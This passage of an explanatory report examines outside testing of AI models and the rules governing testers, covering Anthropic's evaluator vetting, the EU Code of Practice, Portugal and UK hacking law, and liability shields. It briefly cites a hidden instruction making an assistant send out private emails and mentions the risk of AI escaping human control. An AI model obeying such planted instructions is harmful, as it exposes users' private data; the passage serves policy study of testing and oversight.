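The vetting, like that in Anthropic's verification programmes, is reasonable, but it lets Anthropic choose who can check its claims about Mythos. A journalist who wants to know whether the vetting works, or a researcher studying whether the model gives worse answers in Swahili, doesn't obviously qualify. Permission to test a model is also separate from approval to use it. A hospital given access to Mythos for research would still need authorisation under Anthropic's usage policy before trying a jailbreak.

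The public must sometimes take a company's word even for how its model became so capable. Anthropic attributed the sudden improvement in an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to human research rather than help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company describing its most direct evidence for this as "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", though Anthropic shared more with external reviewers.

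Companies are unlikely to invite the pharmacist to test their systems, because they tend to choose people who study the dangers they already have in mind. Anthropic's evaluators include METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and the company has held early talks with Hugging Face. These choices make sense for a company worried about catastrophic risks, but they don't help much with a chatbot that gives in to an anxious parent.

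### Changing who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is sensible, but the company chooses the evaluators and decides whether they meet it. Proposals for stronger independence would take some of that control away from the operator.

With pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund that pays the testers. If the health company and the twenty clinics that rent the same model each contributed $3,000 a year, the fund would have $63,000. No clinic could punish a harsh report by withholding the fee, and testers would need to investigate a flaw in the shared model only once. Pooling would help most with testers who sell their services to the companies they assess, such as Gray Swan. It would do little for METR, which took no fee from Anthropic.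 The researchers in Gujarat raised the money themselves, so the experiment also doesn't show that companies would willingly pay into a pool.

If a third party selected the testers, a company couldn't choose a lenient one. It could still object to a tester for a stated reason, such as the tester's work for a rival. The difficulty is finding enough qualified people. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could measure the same pollutants, but very few groups can judge how fast an AI company's research is accelerating. Many pharmacists could check a chatbot's dosing advice, however, so random assignment would be easier to introduce for ordinary products than for the most advanced research.

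Experience in finance gives little reason to expect that companies would accept this. When the United States reformed the auditing of public companies in 2002, three former heads of its securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but lawmakers did not adopt the idea. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

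A guaranteed right to publish would matter more in AI than in accounting. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so society can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. When an accountant says that a company's books meet a known standard, readers know roughly what she checked. But when METR says that the evidence points to a doubling, its conclusion depends heavily on how it weighed facts that nobody else can see.

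Such a guarantee might lead a company to show its evaluators less. If Anthropic couldn't have redacted anything, it might have kept its research data from METR altogether, and the public would have learned even less. A better compromise would be to let an independent person settle disputed redactions and to give each redaction an expiry date. Information that could speed up a rival's research in November 2026 may be of little use a year later, when the rival has probably worked it out independently.

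A test of a deployed product rarely needs much secrecy, since a published error rate gives rivals almost nothing to copy. If the health company invited the pharmacist to test its product, it could fairly ask her to keep its instructions to the model confidential, but not the error rate she measured.

Even with these measures, an operator can still end the invitation if it dislikes the direction of the work. An agreement could discourage this by fixing the length of the test in advance and requiring a public notice if the operator ends it early or withdraws a question.

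## What have governments decided about who may test?

Operators can withdraw an invitation to test their systems. A law could require them to admit testers, or protect testers they would rather keep out, but governments have mostly done less than that. As of December 2026, none of the main rules in the European Union (EU), Britain or US federal law gives ordinary researchers a right to test a chatbot against its operator's wishes. The fullest protection for AI testers is in a voluntary EU code.

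| Rule | What it offers testers or researchers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Free access for selected evaluators, and a promise not to retaliate | Voluntary |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Data from the largest platforms and search engines | In force |
| Portugal's cybercrime law, Article 8-A | Protection from prosecution for finding vulnerabilities | In force |
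| UK Computer Misuse Act reform | A narrow defence for accredited researchers | Planned, with no bill published |
| UK technology testing defence | Permission for authorised testers to create illegal material | Power in force, but apparently unused |
| US FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Mainly evaluation by the government | Proposed |
| US state liability shields | Checks by licensed private verifiers | Proposed |

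### The EU code for the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but the companies don't have to use outside testers. The European Commission can run its own evaluation or appoint independent experts to do so, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses access.

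Companies can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared it, and the Commission has confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Its chapter on advanced models sets out two separate duties to outside evaluators (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

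When companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice assess a model's risks, they must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). A company is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. This is still testing by invitation, because the company chooses the evaluators, but it can't do without them unless it is exempt.

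The other duty applies after release. A signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released model, to the model's written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also publish its criteria for choosing them. A researcher whom the company rejects can then compare her application with the criteria, which most invited programmes don't allow. But the Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate, so a company could decide that three are enough.

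The Code also limits what a company may do with testers' data. In the required external evaluations, a company may not store or analyse the prompts and answers without the evaluators' permission. Under the access scheme for released models, it may use the results only to assess and reduce risk, and it needs permission to train on them. Without these limits, a company could train its model to pass the test without making it safer.

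Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. This covers both lawsuits and account closures, so it is close to the two safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. Evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't use it to delay publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. By comparison, the published terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties set no end date for secrecy.

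This promise is better than any in the large developers' own bounty policies, but few people can rely on it. It protects evaluators whom the company selects for the access scheme, which is for studying "systemic risks". Under the Code, every signatory must assess four of these: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A biologist testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen could be protected, but the pharmacist could not, because a bad dose of paracetamol is not one of the four and the health company only rents its model. An evaluator punished by a signatory could complain to the Commission, but the Code itself gives her no grounds to sue.

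### Does the right to platform data reach chatbots?

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers a right that doesn't depend on technology companies' goodwill. The article applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

A researcher who wants internal data applies to a national regulator, usually the one where the company has its European base. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can protect the data, and make her results public free of charge. Her project must concern systemic risks in the EU, which this law defines broadly enough to include serious harm to public health. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that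 disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator makes the decision. This part of the system began working in October 2025.

Researchers can ask the company directly for data that anyone can see on the platform, and they don't need a university post. If the law had applied to the Ad Observatory, the New York researchers could have argued that Facebook had to give them some of the data it accused them of scraping.

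Enforcement has been slow. In December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, including through terms of service that banned them from scraping it. X has challenged the fine in court. In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers' access to public data too burdensome.

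Whether Article 40 covers a chatbot depends on what else the chatbot does. A program that writes an answer isn't obviously a platform or a search engine, but ChatGPT also searches the web. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for its search feature in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. Article 40 would apply to the feature only once the Commission had designated it. A chatbot built into a designated platform is easier to bring under the article, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the same law into X's use of the chatbot Grok.

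Even then, Article 40 is a right to data, not a right to test, so it would not permit anyone to run five thousand scripted conversations. The data might be more useful, because records of real conversations could show how often parents actually receive a dangerous dose, which scripted conversations cannot. Privacy would be a serious obstacle, as it was in the New York Times case. Article 40 would not help the pharmacist, because a health company's chatbot will never have 45 million users.

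### Hacking law in Portugal and Britain

American protection for good-faith security research rests largely on a prosecution policy that the Justice Department can withdraw. Portugal has put its protection in a statute, as part of a decree that implements EU cybersecurity rules (HackerOne, *A Safer Future for Security Research*). The decree was due to take effect on 3 April 2026 (Cruz Santos, 2026, *The new Portuguese Legal Regime on Cybersecurity*).

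Portugal's new Article 8-A exempts acts that would otherwise be illegal access or interception, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research*. The researcher must act solely to find vulnerabilities that she did not create. She may do only what is needed to detect the flaw, and techniques such as phishing, installing malware and flooding a service with traffic remain crimes. She must report her findings to the system's owner and the data protection regulator and keep them confidential, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*. Within 10 days of the fix, she must delete any data she obtained.

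The last condition suits ordinary software better than AI, because an AI company may announce a fix that only makes the fault rarer. If the researcher deletes her transcripts ten days after the announcement, she will have trouble showing weeks later that the same prompts still cause the fault.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for security research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised one. The government announced the reform in May 2026 as part of a National Security Bill, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*. The government repeated the promise in a cybersecurity plan on 9 December 2026, but KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) notes that the bill was still unpublished.

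The details disappointed people whom officials had briefed. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems. A researcher would have to stop as soon as she identified a vulnerability, before confirming that it was real. She would also have to be a British national, hold a particular professional accreditation and do the work personally. About 300 people have the accreditation, or 0.4% of the country's nearly 70,000 cybersecurity workers.

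| | Portugal | UK plans, as reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone who meets the conditions | British nationals with an accreditation |
| What she may do | What is needed to detect a vulnerability | Scan systems connected to the internet |
| After finding a flaw | Report it, and delete data within 10 days of the fix | Stop immediately |
| AI testing tools | No special rule | Not addressed |

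The British government is reportedly worried that a broad defence would give criminals an excuse. That concern is fair, but Portugal addresses it by setting conditions on what the researcher does. The CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp Launches Report Showing UK Lagging Behind Peer Nations* presents Portugal as the example to follow. Industry groups told The Record that countries with more permissive rules had not reported trouble prosecuting criminals. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cybersecurity, said that tying protection to certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposal, so the bill may turn out broader.

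The rule about stopping would be especially awkward for testing AI. If a chatbot leaks a stranger's message in one conversation out of 200, a researcher who must stop at the first leak can't measure how often it happens or rule out a fluke.

Neither law is much use to someone testing for harmful output. Portugal's exemption is for vulnerabilities, so it might well cover a researcher who finds that a hidden instruction makes an AI assistant send out private emails. It wouldn't obviously cover one who finds that the assistant shows racial bias or recommends a dangerous dose. The British plan would probably exclude all three, because typing prompts into a chatbot isn't scanning. Both laws concern criminal charges, so an operator could still close a tester's account or sue her for breach of contract.

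### Testing for images that are illegal to create

A successful test for most kinds of harmful output produces something unpleasant but lawful. Child sexual abuse material is the hardest case because a tester who gets past an image generator's safeguards against it has created an illegal image. Creating, possessing or distributing such images is already a crime in Britain when AI makes them, according to the UK government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act (2026).

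Testers have therefore used indirect methods. They can check whether a model will produce sexual images of adults and, separately, ordinary images of children, on the theory that a model able to do both could combine them. They can also search the training data. In 2023, Stanford researchers compared digital fingerprints of pictures in LAION-5B, a public collection used to train image generators, with lists of known abuse images. They found more than a thousand matches that were confirmed by child protection organisations or other checks. Both methods can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether its safeguards would block a request for abuse images.

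Britain has now made direct testing possible in principle. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a secretary of state make regulations giving authorised testers a defence. The defence covers testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone built or adapted it to do so. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover the government's costs.

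The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but the government doesn't appear to have made any regulations under it, and nobody has the defence until it does. A related offence of making or possessing an AI tool adapted to create child abuse images hadn't come into force by August.

The government originally presented the scheme as a way for technology companies and child protection charities to test models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The scheme also includes extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, according to Home Office minister Hanson's (2025) *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The final list of offences also covers guides to abusing children. A minister can add other offences by regulation, but the list doesn't currently cover bomb-making instructions,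 for example.

Officials had good reasons to move slowly, because a tester's computer could end up holding thousands of illegal images, and a leak would spread the material the scheme is meant to prevent. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government planned to set up a group of experts to guard against leaks and support testers, who could find the work distressing. A UK government policy paper explains that ministers left the details to regulations so that they could adapt them, and that a criminal fine might be needed for authorised testers who seriously breach the safety conditions.

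The scheme still leaves operators with a lot of control over tests of hosted models. The listed offences don't include those in the Computer Misuse Act, and a defence to a criminal charge doesn't override terms of service, so an operator could close the account of a charity that the minister had authorised. If the model ran in the United States, the company would also have to report any apparent abuse images to an American clearing house, and a British authorisation would be no defence in an American court. The scheme would work best for companies testing their own models, for outsiders they invite, and for models that anyone can download.

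Testing is also voluntary for developers. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the power but wanted testing to be compulsory. When testing is voluntary, the companies most likely to apply are the ones already trying to prevent abuse, and a careless developer can avoid learning what its model will produce.

American federal law offers testers far less. A person charged with possessing child sexual abuse images has a defence if she had fewer than three and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. The defence was presumably meant for people who come across an image by accident, and it covers possession, not creation. If a tester sent an image generator 500 prompts and its safeguards failed 1% of the time, she would have five images, too many for the defence, and she would have caused the model to make all of them.

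A federal judge in Wisconsin ruled in February 2025 that the Constitution protected a man's private possession of obscene AI-generated images at home. The judge let the charges of producing and sending such images stand, and the government appealed. Gullon-Scott (2026), *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain*, discusses how far US and British laws differ. The ruling gives little protection to American testers, who have to make the images and would want to tell the operator about them.

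### Should governments make testing compulsory?

In December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of the most advanced AI models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that most of these models come from the United States and China, so Britain might lose access to them if it passed such a law alone.

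The risk is real but hard to judge. A developer could delay a British release if complying cost more than British customers were worth. But several American developers accepted the EU Code's duty to use outside evaluators and kept selling in Europe, although the EU is a much bigger market. Reynolds's argument also doesn't apply to a law that only stops companies from suing testers, because such a law wouldn't require any company to hand over a model.

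Testers who rely on a company's cooperation run the risk that its government will object, even if neither they nor the company has done anything wrong. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, then dropped the request by October.

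California requires the largest developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. A company can comply by disclosing that none were. Members of Congress have proposed three stronger measures, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

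| Proposal | Main feature | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |

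A government evaluator has powers that METR lacked at Anthropic, which could decline its requests. But the evaluator answers to a government that has its own reasons to promote the industry or keep a finding secret. These powers also don't by themselves protect an independent researcher who tests the product after its release. A regulator worried about weapons and runaway AI agents may never look at dosing advice.

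The SAFE AI Act, however, combines liability with compulsory access. Higher liability alone can discourage a company from allowing tests, but if the company can't turn evaluators away, its cheapest option is more likely to be fixing what they find. This reasoning covers only the flaws the evaluators look for. Higher liability could still make the company less welcoming to outsiders looking for other flaws.

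### Liability shields for verified developers

Some state proposals would reward companies for accepting tests rather than require them to. One example is California's Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. In an early version, the state's attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI systems. A developer later sued over an injury or damaged property could have used the certificate as a defence.

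The idea draws on *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They proposed that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum rate of harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. California's bill instead made certification voluntary and offered legal protection as an incentive.

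Supporters argue that legislators can't write technical standards fast enough, and that specialist bodies could revise theirs every few months and pay salaries that governments can't. They also think the present system serves nobody well, since a developer can't know in advance what a jury will consider reasonable care. A liability shield would give the company a financial reason to let a tester in, by offering legal protection instead of money.

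Certification would make it harder for some injured people to get compensation. If a child was harmed because a certified chatbot recommended too much paracetamol, the parents might have to overcome the legal protection the certificate gave the company before a court considered anything else. The public could still be better off if certification prevented many more injuries than it left uncompensated. It would be worse off if the verifiers were lenient, and companies would have a reason to prefer lenient ones.

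Suppose legal protection is worth $300,000 a year to the health company, and every verifier charges $60,000. A strict verifier has a 70% chance of certifying the chatbot, and a lenient one has a 95% chance. After the fee, the company's expected gain is $150,000 from the strict verifier and $225,000 from the lenient one. It would therefore pay the lenient one up to $75,000 more, and the verifiers would know this. Sellers of mortgage securities likewise chose and paid the credit-rating agencies, which gave many of those securities their highest rating before the 2008 financial crisis.

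Supporters reply that the state could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. That threat would be real if somebody checked the verifiers' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Without such checks, the state probably wouldn't learn that a verifier was lenient until people had been hurt. Assigning verifiers at random would remove the company's choice, but also much of the competition that is supposed to make private regulators better than public ones.

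Cost could favour large companies. OpenAI could easily afford a $60,000 fee, which would be a serious expense for a firm that sells a chatbot to twenty clinics. Without a certificate, the small firm keeps the full legal risk, and its customers may assume the product is unsafe. Large developers could also help write the standards around methods they already use. That would be industry capture even if nobody behaved improperly, because the verifiers would draw many of their experts from the same few companies.

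Verifiers would also need good security, because one that held confidential details of several companies' models would be a more valuable target than any single evaluator.

A certificate can also go out of date sooner than the law allows for. If a verifier approves the health company's chatbot in January and the company changes the underlying model in March, a child hurt in June was using a product that nobody had verified. The shield should lapse after a substantial change, or at least stop covering harms that the change caused.

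Licensed verifiers could easily become a substitute for outside testing. A company with a certificate already has its legal protection, so it would gain little from the pharmacist's report and might still fear the publicity. Legislators could prevent this by making the protection depend on how the company treats outside testers. The company would lose its protection for any harm that a tester had reported and it had failed to address within a reasonable time. It would get no protection at all if it banned people for testing in good faith. The company would then have a reason to read the pharmacist's email, because it would lose its best defence by ignoring it.
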